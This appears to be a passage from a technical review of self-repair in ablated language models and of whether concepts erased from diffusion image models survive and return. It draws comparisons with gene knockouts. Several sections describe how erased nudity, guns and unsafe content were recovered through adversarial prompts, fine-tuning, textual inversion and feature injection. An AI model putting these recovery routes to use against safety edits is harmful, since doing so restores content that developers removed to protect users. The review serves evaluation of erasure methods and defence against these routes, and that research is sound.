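- **Use very small reductions.** A counterweight should respond to a dose of 0.9, but a part with a threshold should not. The dose nearest to normal in their experiments was $+½$.
- **Hide the core's signal from one later part of the intact model.** If that part is a counterweight, the margin should rise. If it is a dormant backup that is responding to the signal's absence, it should switch on and duplicate the core's work.

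The last experiment would need careful interpretation because both outcomes could raise the margin. Researchers would have to measure the part's own activation to tell whether it had stopped lowering the margin or started raising it.

It is also unclear how much of the scatter in Rushing and Nanda's results the dose law explains. If every prompt receives a different dose, repair should vary between prompts. But calculating a dose requires a partner statement with the opposite answer, which ordinary text lacks. So far the law covers true-or-false verdicts in four models and the choice of a name in one small model.

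Normalisation plays almost no part in these results, accounting for at most 4.5% in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in a partner's activation keeps the residual stream at roughly the same size, whereas deleting a head's output tends to shrink it.

### Where the biological comparison works

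Transcriptional adaptation is a poor model for self-repair. In transcriptional adaptation, decaying RNA, rather than the loss of the gene's function, triggers a cell to change how much of another gene's product it makes. An ablated attention head leaves nothing comparable to that RNA, so later layers can respond only to changes in the residual stream. The effect of normalisation is the closest equivalent to this trigger, because it depends on the stream's size and not on what the missing head was doing.

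The feedback between RPL22 and its relative is a better match for compensation in models. In both cases, one part inhibits another during normal operation, and the inhibition ends when the first part is lost. The effect lasts longer in the mouse, which has more of the other protein throughout its tissues for as long as the inhibition is missing. A model's weights don't change, so it processes the next input afresh.

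These experiments show no clear counterpart to need-based upregulation. A counterweight weakens whenever the core's signal is weak, whether or not the model would otherwise answer wrongly.

The comparison between organisms and models is most useful as a warning that, in both fields, researchers who remove the same part in different ways can reach different conclusions about how much it matters.

| Way of removing the part | What remains | Effect on the result |
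|---|---|---|
| Mutation whose RNA decays | RNA fragments | Related genes may rise and hide the loss |
| Deletion of the whole gene | No RNA | Little or no such rise, and often worse defects |
| Knockdown | Some RNA or protein | No rise in *egfl7*'s relatives, but possible toxic effects |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | May insert the opposite signal, and tends to shrink the stream |
| Mean ablation | The average output | Removes the signal on average, but not for each prompt |
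| Resample ablation | Output from another text | Varies with the text that supplies it |

In GPT-2 small, even mean ablation, which seems the most neutral choice, put one of the two core heads outside the normal range of doses on 40% of the prompt pairs and the other on 8%. A researcher who compared the two heads by this method would be comparing the effects of different treatments.

Geneticists account for compensation by comparing the ordinary knockout with a mutant that makes no RNA from the gene. The nearest equivalent in a model is to ablate a part twice, once with all later parts held at their original outputs and once with them free to respond. The difference between the two results is the self-repair. It includes any rescaling if the experimenter also holds the normalisation fixed in the first run.

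When concept erasure edits a model's weights, it weakens a signal on every run. Components that normally counteract that signal would therefore also do so less on every run, without any training. This could preserve the concept at reduced strength, but it could not restore the concept further over time. Other parts of the model could take over the work permanently, as other genes do in a mutant fish, only if the weights changed again.

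## What remains inside a model after erasure

After a concept is erased, a model that no longer draws a horse may still contain most of what it needs to draw one. The same doubt arises with gene knockouts, where a trait can survive because other genes compensate for the lost one or because the knockout failed and the gene still works.

### Knockouts that still make protein

Geneticists often disable genes with CRISPR–Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters of DNA. Cells read a gene's RNA three letters at a time, so adding or losing a number of letters that isn't a multiple of three makes the cell misread the rest of the gene and usually creates an early stop signal. Researchers commonly confirm the mutation by sequencing the DNA and expect the protein to be gone.

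Smits, Ziebell and colleagues (2019), in *Biological plasticity rescues target activity in CRISPR knock outs*, measured the protein itself in 193 human cell lines, each with such a mutation in one of 136 genes. About a third of the lines still had more than a tenth of the normal amount. Some of these readings must be false, because in a control sample without any bacteria, 8% of the bacterial proteins they looked for also appeared to exceed a tenth of their reference level. Correcting for that error rate lowers the share of lines with leftover protein to about 27%. *CRISPR-Cas9-based mutagenesis frequently provokes on-target mRNA misregulation* describes a smaller check on the same type of cell, in which 4 of 13 knockout lines made unexpected new proteins.

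Cells get around the mutation in two ways. They assemble a gene's RNA from segments called exons, and sometimes they skip the exon with the mutation. If the remaining exons still fit the three-letter pattern, the cell makes a protein with a piece missing from the middle. In other cell lines, the cell starts building the protein at a later start signal, beyond the mutation, so the protein lacks its beginning. These shortened proteins can still partly work. In a *BRD4* knockout, the remaining protein had lost one of its two binding regions, but the other still worked.

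Protein that remains after a gene is knocked out can affect whether an animal survives. *Escaping from CRISPR–Cas-mediated knockout* reports that mice died within four weeks when researchers removed the whole *RHBDF1* gene. Mice with a CRISPR knockout of the same gene were healthy and fertile because their cells used a later start signal and made a shortened, working protein. El-Brolosy and colleagues also found that deleting a whole gene did more harm than a small mutation, but they traced the difference to related genes becoming more active after the small mutation. When a knockout is milder than a full deletion, either explanation is therefore possible until someone measures the protein.

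Even that measurement can mislead in both directions. In two cell lines with a mutated *NGLY1* gene, Smits and colleagues detected none of the enzyme, yet the cells kept 60% to 65% of the normal activity, and a drug that blocks the enzyme reduced it further. In one *DNMT1* knockout, they measured about 10% of the normal protein, close to the instrument's noise level, but the cells showed little or no sign of enzyme activity.

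### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two accounts of how erasure works. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer steers it there. In destruction-based removal, pictures of the concept have themselves become unlikely, whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the ESD method, separates the two:

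$$\nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c\,|\,x)$$

The left side is the direction in which the model should change an unfinished picture $x$ for a prompt $c$. The first term on the right depends only on $p(x)$, how likely the picture is in general, and the second is the prompt's effect. Avoidance changes the second term, while destruction lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of the concept.

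If an erasure method only makes a model avoid a concept, the model should still be able to produce it by some other route. Lu and colleagues tried several routes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing ten objects and three painters' styles with seven methods. They used textual inversion to search for text vectors that reproduce the concept. They had the edited model complete pictures that were partly masked or that the original model had begun. They also added extra noise at each denoising step to explore more possible pictures. In the final version of the study, they trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in unfinished pictures and used it to steer the model.

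The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept named at the top of each column. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

| Method | Target: plain prompt | Target: textual inversion | Target: finishing a picture begun by the original | Target: extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
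|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven methods look successful when tested with plain prompts, but they differ on the other tests. The results for UCE and both forms of ESD fit avoidance, which is likely given their design. UCE changes only how the text enters the model, and ESD's loss trains only the prediction made with the target's name in the prompt. Gradient ascent fits destruction best. STEREO, RECE and the task vector method resist some tests and fail others, so they don't fit either account neatly. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

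Lu and colleagues also looked at what replaces the concept as the erasure gets stronger. If guidance still works but the target has become unlikely, the prompt should lead to a similar concept. Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to settle on one consistent replacement, while ESD gave more varied images, closer to what the model generates without a prompt. They note that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement, so this is only supporting evidence.

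The methods that best resist recovery of the erased concept also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO produced recognisable pictures of unrelated concepts only about half the time, compared with at least 70% for UCE, RECE and ESD. General damage could also make recovery fail, but it can't fully explain the gradient ascent result, because textual inversion recovered the target in under 1% of pictures, far below the rate for unrelated concepts.

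These tests are stronger evidence that a concept survives erasure when they give the model less information about it. Textual inversion fits a new text vector to example pictures of the target. It was developed to personalise models with new content, so its success may partly reflect what the vector supplies. A picture begun by the original model already contains some of the target's layout. In the masking test, the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden, and still recognised the target 62% of the time after gradient ascent. Extra noise carries no information about the target, so the rates of 22% to 31% for UCE and ESD are the best evidence in the table that these models can still draw it. Lu and colleagues ran that test several times per prompt and kept the picture closest to the target, which raises the rate, but a model unable to draw the target would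 still fail.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) suggest a stricter criterion, that after a real erasure no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of the target. They worked backwards from pictures of erased concepts to the noise that would generate them, and found noise as likely as that for ordinary pictures. Here too, the picture given to the search already contains the concept, so the result would be more informative if the same search were also run on pictures of things the model had never learned.

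### Putting a concept's features back

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audit the edited model by changing its activations while keeping the prompt and weights fixed. They use sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to the target concept in the original model but respond less after erasure. They then add those features back while the edited model runs.

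They begin with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They keep cases where the original model draws the cat and the edited model doesn't. They pick the three places in the network, out of 38, where the original model's activations differ most between the two prompts, and train an autoencoder at each, using only the original model. For each feature, let $\mu_N$ be the average difference between the two prompts in the original model, $\mu_E$ the same difference in the edited one, and $s$ the variation of the original difference across prompts. The feature's score is

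$$\frac{|\mu_N|}{s}\,(1 - R), \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N} \text{ limited to between 0 and 1}$$

If a feature responds to the cat by 2.0 in the original and 0.2 in the edited model, $R$ is 0.1, so erasure has removed 90% of the response. The audit takes the ten features with the highest scores at each place. With some rescaling left out, the intervention is

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i \mu_{N,i}\,w_i$$

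where $w_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $\alpha$ is a strength chosen on separate scenes. The same vector goes in at every denoising step, at every position in the picture and for every prompt.

A matched control applies the same values to other features chosen at random. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the real features outperform the random ones in a paired statistical test and their success rate across the pictures is at least 20 percentage points higher. They tested six methods on 13 concepts, and 67 of the combinations had enough usable cases. The table counts recoveries under the better of two rules for choosing places in the network. SPEED and SDErasure are two other methods that edit cross-attention.

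| Method | Weights changed | Objects and nudity recovered | Styles, characters and logos recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention | 5 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 5 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| SDErasure | Cross-attention | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| SPEED | Cross-attention | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| ESD-u | Everything except cross-attention | 3 of 5 | 2 of 8 |

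At one set of locations in the model, the chosen features brought back the target in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 2% for random features of equal strength and 4% for features chosen for a different concept. These controls rule out the simplest false positives, because they show that neither a disturbance of the same strength nor features for another concept are enough to produce the effect.

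The detectors can still mistake fragments for the target. Some pictures had cat fur but no cat, and some recovered bicycles were repeated frames that replaced the person in the prompt. Shi and colleagues therefore checked whether the picture also stayed similar to the edited model's original scene, and 31 of the 40 recovered combinations passed. Three people judged a sample of pictures for cats erased with UCE. They found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of the 20 pictures with the real features and in one of the 20 with random features.

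The recovery rates are probably too high, because the researchers used some of the test results to choose the method and reused the test scenes. They call the main results exploratory. For cats erased with UCE, the better of the two rules gave 76%. On new scenes, with everything fixed beforehand, the target came back in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), against none for random features. The effect is still real but falls short of their 20-point threshold. A trial on FLUX gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, a difference that could easily be chance.

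A harder problem is that the added vector comes from the original model and can make the edited model draw the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Success therefore shows that the later layers still turn this direction into a cat, but not that the edited model would produce the direction by itself. Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how much information remains after erasure. Their controls change only the direction. The missing control is to add the same vector to a model trained without cats. Such a model may organise its activations differently, so the researchers would first have to find out how to translate the vector.

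### A network small enough to read

Nobody can read from the weights of Stable Diffusion whether it contains a horse. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks in which this is possible. The network receives a list of true or false inputs and learns a formula such as

$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h) \vee \dots$$

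which is true when all the inputs in at least one bracket are true. Each bracket, or clause, stands for a concept. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of a particular clause and push the answer towards "true". Others cancel false alarms from stray inputs. A researcher can therefore look up where the network stores a clause.

Kodama and colleagues erased a clause using gradient ascent, the task vector method and distillation. For distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to copy the original's answers on examples without the clause. They chose settings at which the resulting network no longer recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.

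They compared the weights before and after erasure using cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. They also trained the erased networks further and counted the steps until the clause came back, up to a limit of 60.

| Method | Distance, neurons that detect clauses | Distance, neurons that cancel false alarms | Steps to return, trained on the target | Steps to return, trained on other clauses |
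|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% never) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector method removed the behaviour but left the pattern of weights almost unchanged. For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 1.0 on each of a clause's four inputs and switches on when their sum exceeds 3.5. The clause gives a sum of 4.0, so the neuron switches on. If erasure lowers each weight to 0.85, the sum falls to 3.4 and the neuron stays off. The clause would be undetectable in any test of the output, but the four weights would still single out the same inputs, and the cosine distance between the original and new weights would be zero.

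The distance is less informative for distillation. Two networks that start from different random weights usually store the same clause in different neurons, so a distance near 1 would be normal even if the new network had learned everything. The return times are better evidence. Training the distilled network on the other clauses never restored the target, and neither did training it on all the clauses, including the target. With only the target's own examples, it needed 17 steps, which is probably close to what a network needs to learn the clause for the first time. Networks treated with the other two methods needed 7 and 10 steps, which suggests that much of the clause had survived in them.

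Kodama and colleagues also asked whether the weights drift back by accident or retrace their path. For each neuron and clause, they compared the weight change during further training with the change that would undo the erasure. After task vector erasure, an average of 91% to 100% of the movement lay along the same line, compared with about 30% to 40% expected for random movement in four to eight dimensions. They take this as evidence of a directed reversal, but their measure ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line. A clause's inputs also play interchangeable roles, so almost any training would raise or lower their weights together, which alone would keep the movement on one line. A signed measure would help separate these explanations.

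### When a concept counts as deleted

A model may retain a trace of an erased concept without being able to use it. For example, a classifier trained on the activations of a UCE-edited model could distinguish prompts about horses from prompts about donkeys even if the model could no longer draw a horse, because the unedited text encoder still gives the two words different vectors. Changing the trace and checking whether the images change is a better test, since it shows whether later layers respond to the trace.

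Some traces also survive because the method never changed the part of the model that holds them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this in a small network that compresses a list of features into a shorter hidden vector and then reconstructs them. If training can change only the reconstruction stage, it can silence one feature's output but cannot alter the hidden vector, so finding the feature there is not evidence of what suppression tends to preserve. When training can also change the compression stage, the loss terms for the other outputs can weaken the silenced feature's representation. The same caution applies to traces found outside cross-attention after UCE or ESD-x, which change only cross-attention weights.

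A failed probe doesn't by itself show that a concept is gone. Lu and colleagues found cases in which extra noise brought back a church after textual inversion and a search for adversarial prompts had both failed. In Shi and colleagues' audit, the selected features didn't restore the brushwork of Monet or Kirchner, but adding the full average difference between prompts did. Even if a probe fails in all of 48 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

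The most convincing comparison is with a model trained in the same way but without the concept. This is the counterpart of Smits and colleagues' sample without bacteria, because it shows what a test reports when there is nothing to find. A claim of deletion would be justified if all of the following held:

- The tests recover the concept reliably from models known to have only suppressed it.
- Several different kinds of test, including ones that supply information about the concept, recover it no more often from the edited model than from the model trained without it.
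- The edited model relearns the concept no faster than the other model learns it.
- The edited model still draws or answers other things about as well, so general damage can't explain the failures.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that retraining a large model from scratch for every removal is impractical, and it tests whether features can be restored instead. Small models can be retrained for a full comparison, and Wybitul and colleagues used a language model trained without biology to decide when to stop unlearning. However, filtering the training data doesn't guarantee a reference model free of the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, still produced nudity after training on filtered images.

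An option that takes less compute is to fine-tune a model on an invented character, erase the character, and compare the result with the model from before fine-tuning. This would show whether an erasure method can delete anything. But it might make the method look better than it is, because Ataee and Triantafillou found that NPO removed knowledge from fine-tuning much more cleanly than knowledge from the original training.

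## Return of erased concepts when image models are trained further

Many people who download an open image model fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a small set of new pictures, usually to add a subject or a style. DreamBooth teaches a model one subject, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. LoRA freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Custom Diffusion ties a new subject to a new word by changing a small part of the network. Fine-tuning can bring back a concept that the developer erased, even if the user has no interest in that concept.

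*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore says developers should report erasure persistence, or how well a removal survives later training, along with how thoroughly the concept was removed and how well other concepts were preserved.

### Celebrities who return

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call the return of erased concepts after further training "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. In their opening example, MACE removes Stable Diffusion 1.4's ability to draw Jennifer Aniston, and fine-tuning the model on other, randomly chosen celebrities restores it.

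The researchers tested seven erasure methods in three experiments. In the first, each method erased 100 celebrities. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, and used a face classifier to check whether new portraits showed the person named in the prompt. In the second, they erased automobiles, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on pictures of things such as trout, bees and roses. In the third, they erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, then fine-tuned on harmless pictures.

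The table gives the percentage of pictures that contained the erased concept before and after fine-tuning. SDD, which trains the model to ignore the concept's name, has no result for unsafe content because it left the model unable to draw anything.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
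| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |

Some of the small rises mean little, because SalUn had hardly erased the objects and UCE had hardly erased the unsafe content. MACE's object rate fell slightly, although Suriyakumar and colleagues report modest resurgence for it on every task. Iron Man, a fictional character, returned less often than the celebrities did, appearing in 10% of pictures after ESD and 37% after EraseDiff.

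Erased concepts can return after much less training. Ten celebrities erased with MACE reappeared in 16% of portraits after further training on only 50 pictures, and in 12% after only 20 training steps on 250 pictures.

With ESD, resurgence rose sharply with the number of celebrities or objects erased at once. The other six methods showed no such trend. Suriyakumar and colleagues could not test this with fictional characters because erasing more than one badly damaged the others.

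They also found that an erased object sometimes appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. For instance, a model fine-tuned after MACE had erased automobiles drew an automobile when prompted for an airplane. They consider this more worrying than ordinary resurgence, but it was rare, occurring in at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts for any method.

### Why UCE holds out

The celebrities that UCE erased did not return even when the researchers retrained the cross-attention weights that UCE had edited. They may still have been in the model, since Lu and colleagues searched for new text vectors and often recovered concepts that UCE had erased. A concept can therefore remain in a model without returning during fine-tuning, so whether an erasure survives fine-tuning is a poor test of whether the concept was deleted.

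Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE resists resurgence because it maps the name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity". The other methods' side effects may also explain the difference. ESD has no retain term, so it disturbs the names of other celebrities as well. Fine-tuning the model on those celebrities repairs the disturbance, and the repair may extend to the erased names because they share the same weights. UCE leaves the other names nearly unchanged, so fine-tuning has little to repair. EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn, which damaged composition most in the tests of Komaei Koma and colleagues, are also among the methods with the most resurgence here. Researchers could test this idea by checking whether damage to neighbouring concepts before fine-tuning predicts how much of the target returns.

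UCE's resistance to further training seems to depend on the concept having a name. After Li and colleagues erased nudity with UCE and then trained the model to generate a particular dog, the share of prompts that produced nudity rose from 28% to 54%. Many of those prompts describe a painting or a goddess without asking for nudity, so redirecting a few words doesn't stop them all from producing it.

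### The linear model

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler network, a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise in its input:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}\,\|W x_t - \epsilon\|^2, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean data, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise. The forgotten concept is a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, and the erasure is perfect, so $W$ has no output in those directions. The gradients from the new data span another set of directions, $\mathcal{S}$. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how closely $\mathcal{S}$ aligns with $\mathcal{C}$. If $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are each a single direction and the angle between them is $\theta$, then $\gamma = \cos^2\theta$.

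The first result is a minimum for the part of the gradient that lies in the forgotten directions:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\| \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The second concerns how far the weights then move. This depends on the curvature of the loss, because where the loss is flat, the same gradient carries the weights further before it levels off:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\,\Delta W\| \ge \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda + (1-\alpha_t)}$$

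Here $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the new data in the forgotten directions. The published theorem has an extra factor of 2, but the proof supports only the version above.

In a two-dimensional example, the forgotten concept lies along the horizontal axis and the new data lie at 60 degrees to it, so $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\sqrt{\gamma} = 0.5$. With $\alpha_t = 0.75$, the gradient along the horizontal axis is at least $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If the new data have a variance of 1 along that axis, the denominator is $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$, and the weight moves by at least 0.25. If the variance is 0.2, the denominator falls to 0.4 and the minimum movement rises to about 0.63. At 90 degrees there is no overlap, and both minimums are zero.

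Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable and that more overlap makes it stronger. The mathematics supports less than this, because a rising minimum does not show that the quantity itself rises. In this model we can calculate the gradient exactly. With $\Sigma_t$ for the covariance of the noisy data and $I$ for the identity matrix, it is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_t = 2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right)$$

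$W$ contributes nothing along the forgotten axis, so the gradient in the example has a size of exactly 1 at every angle, including 90 degrees. The network has to predict noise, which points in all directions whatever the pictures contain.

The weight can also move without the concept returning. At 90 degrees, the new data have no variance along the forgotten axis, and the weight there grows from 0 to 2, further than in either case above. But a network with that weight treats everything along the axis as noise and removes it. The linear model therefore shows that fine-tuning will change the weights in forgotten directions, but not that the forgotten pictures come back or that similar data bring them back faster. It also assumes perfect erasure, which few real methods seem to achieve.

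### How much training, and on what

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) examined whether an erased concept's return depends on its similarity to the concept used for further training. They took models edited to remove golf balls and fine-tuned them on ten other concepts in turn, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards, with 50 generated pictures of each. They prompted the picture generator to leave out golf balls and used a classifier to discard any pictures that still contained them.

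After ESD-u erased golf balls from the model, a classifier found them in none of the test pictures. With further training, the share of pictures with golf balls rose to 34% after four concepts, 53% after seven and 54% after all ten. The final share was 46% for SalUn, 15% for MACE, 11% for UCE and 4% for Receler. For dogs erased with ESD, the share rose from 18% to 100%.

These results provide less evidence about similarity than the experiment was designed to provide. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the concepts as ordered both by rising similarity to the target and by rising distance from it. If the nearest concepts came first, they accounted for most of the return, but the model had also had the least training by then, so the sequence alone can't separate the effect of similarity from that of the amount of training. Other experiments show that similarity isn't necessary.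 Training on trout and roses brought back ships, and in tests by Li and colleagues, training on four pictures of a dog was enough to bring back some guns.

George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier rate is at least 30% and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. This rule misses some revivals. For example, Receler counts as resisting the return of nudity, although the classifier rate rose from 0% to 61%.

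*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that golf balls returned after ESD-u with only 50 fine-tuning images, and that a style took longer to return than an object. It attributes the difference to styles being stored across many parts of the network and objects in only a few. Styles did not consistently take longer to return in George and colleagues' results. With ESD-u, Van Gogh's style returned after five concepts and golf balls after four, but with SalUn, the style returned after one and golf balls after three.

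Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether training aimed at an erased concept can restore it. They erased ten objects and five painters' styles with ESD and UCE. One test used DreamBooth on a few pictures of the erased concept. The other reversed ESD's negative guidance, so that training pushed the model towards the concept. For the original model, a classifier's average accuracy on the objects was 74.9%.

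| Erasure method | After erasure (%) | After reversed guidance (%) | After DreamBooth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

In timed runs for one object, each kind of training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had been dormant. But DreamBooth is meant to teach models subjects they have never seen, so its success here could be ordinary learning. The style results support this explanation. After DreamBooth, the ESD-edited model scored 0.97 for Caravaggio, while the original model had scored only 0.23. Restoring the original model's abilities could not raise the score so far above the original's, so the example pictures must have supplied much of the result. The reversed guidance has a similar problem if its signal comes from the original model, as the formulas seem to imply, because the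 edited model would then be learning from an intact copy.

A later experiment in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* also retrained models on the erased concept, using 2,000 Van Gogh pictures generated by the original model. For CeFlune, the method the paper introduces, the share of pictures without his style fell from 99% to 0% within 100 steps. For AdvUnlearn, it fell only from 92% to 72.5%. Resistance to retraining on an erased concept therefore varies a lot between methods, but without a comparison model that had never learned the style, it is unclear how much of the fast recovery came from knowledge that remained after erasure.

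### Attention heads that fine-tuning leaves alone

Li and colleagues searched the network for parts that fine-tuning hardly changes. They fine-tuned the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five ordinary subjects (a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower) with DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. At intervals, they recorded the output of every attention head on the same prompts and starting noise, and compared it with the head's original output in two ways.

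The first comparison concerns direction. A head's outputs vary mostly along a few directions, and Li and colleagues keep the eight most important. If $U_0$ holds those directions before fine-tuning and $U$ holds them afterwards, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{\|U_0^{T}U\|_F^2}{8}$$

The similarity is 1 if the head still uses the same eight-dimensional space and 0 if it has moved to a perpendicular one. If six directions stay and two turn perpendicular to all the old ones, the similarity is 0.75. The second comparison measures the deviation in strength as $|\log(m/m_0)|$, where $m_0$ and $m$ are the average sizes of the output before and after. Doubling and halving therefore give the same deviation.

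A head's stability score combines these over all the fine-tuning runs:

$$\text{score} = \text{lowest Sim} + \text{average Sim} - \text{variation in Sim} - (\text{largest deviation} + \text{variation in strength})$$

A head that never changes scores 2. A head scores 1.75 if its lowest similarity is 0.90, its average similarity is 0.95, its variation is 0.02, its largest deviation is 0.05 and its variation in strength is 0.03. Using the worst case across runs keeps a head from ranking high when it is stable under only one kind of fine-tuning.

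Li and colleagues then erased concepts with existing methods, fine-tuned the edited models, and measured how far each head's output was from the original model's. The 30 most stable heads were consistently closer to the original than 30 random heads or the 30 least stable. Li and colleagues interpret this as drift, in which fine-tuning pulls the stable heads back towards their old outputs and so undoes any erasure stored there. However, they compare the distances only after fine-tuning, when heads whose outputs the erasure had barely changed would also be close. Demonstrating drift would also require each head's distance before fine-tuning.

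Their own method, SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure), erases concepts without changing these heads. Like ESD, it trains with negative guidance, and it uses both prompts and example pictures to cover more forms of the target. During training, it sets the gradient to zero for the weights of the 30 most stable cross-attention heads, so only other weights change.

The table compares it with six other methods, before and after fine-tuning each edited model with DreamBooth on four pictures of a dog. Co-Erasing also uses example pictures, and ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during erasure. The figures are the percentage of prompts that produced the target. Adversarial prompts are optimised by a search to bring the target back.

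| Method | Gun, plain prompts | Gun, adversarial | Nudity, plain prompts | Nudity, adversarial | Van Gogh, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 44 → 50 | 76 → 91 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 28 → 54 | 86 → 89 | 2 → 2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 64 → 70 | 52 → 83 | 94 → 95 | 32 → 40 |
| SPM | 22 → 24 | 60 → 68 | 44 → 58 | 92 → 94 | 42 → 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 2 → 30 | 12 → 77 | 2 → 8 |
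| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 12 → 14 | 38 → 38 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 6 | 14 → 26 | 0 → 4 |

Co-Erasing removed nudity as well as SHACE did, but further training on a few pictures of a dog then undid most of its protection against adversarial prompts, so testing a model before release is not enough. SHACE has the lowest final rate in every column except the last, where UCE does better. For nudity, though, ResAlign's rates rose less than SHACE's on both kinds of prompt, and SHACE finished lower because it had started lower. Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 prompts, so a gap of two points may come from a single picture.

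SHACE kept guns rare when Li and colleagues varied the later training. Guns appeared for 8% of plain prompts after three times as many steps, and for 4% when the new subject was a person or a vase. Testing other subjects matters because a dog was also one of the subjects used to choose the stable heads. The rate was also 4% with two fine-tuning methods that had not been used to choose the heads. The edited model learned its new subjects about as well as the original model did, so the erasure does not last simply because SHACE blocks new learning.

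It is less clear that the stability of the heads is responsible. One could equally expect the opposite result, since fine-tuning changes the unstable heads most and might overwrite an erasure there first. Li and colleagues compared different choices of frozen heads for the concept "gun".

| Heads frozen during erasure | Plain prompts (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
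| 30 most stable | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |
| 30 random | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |

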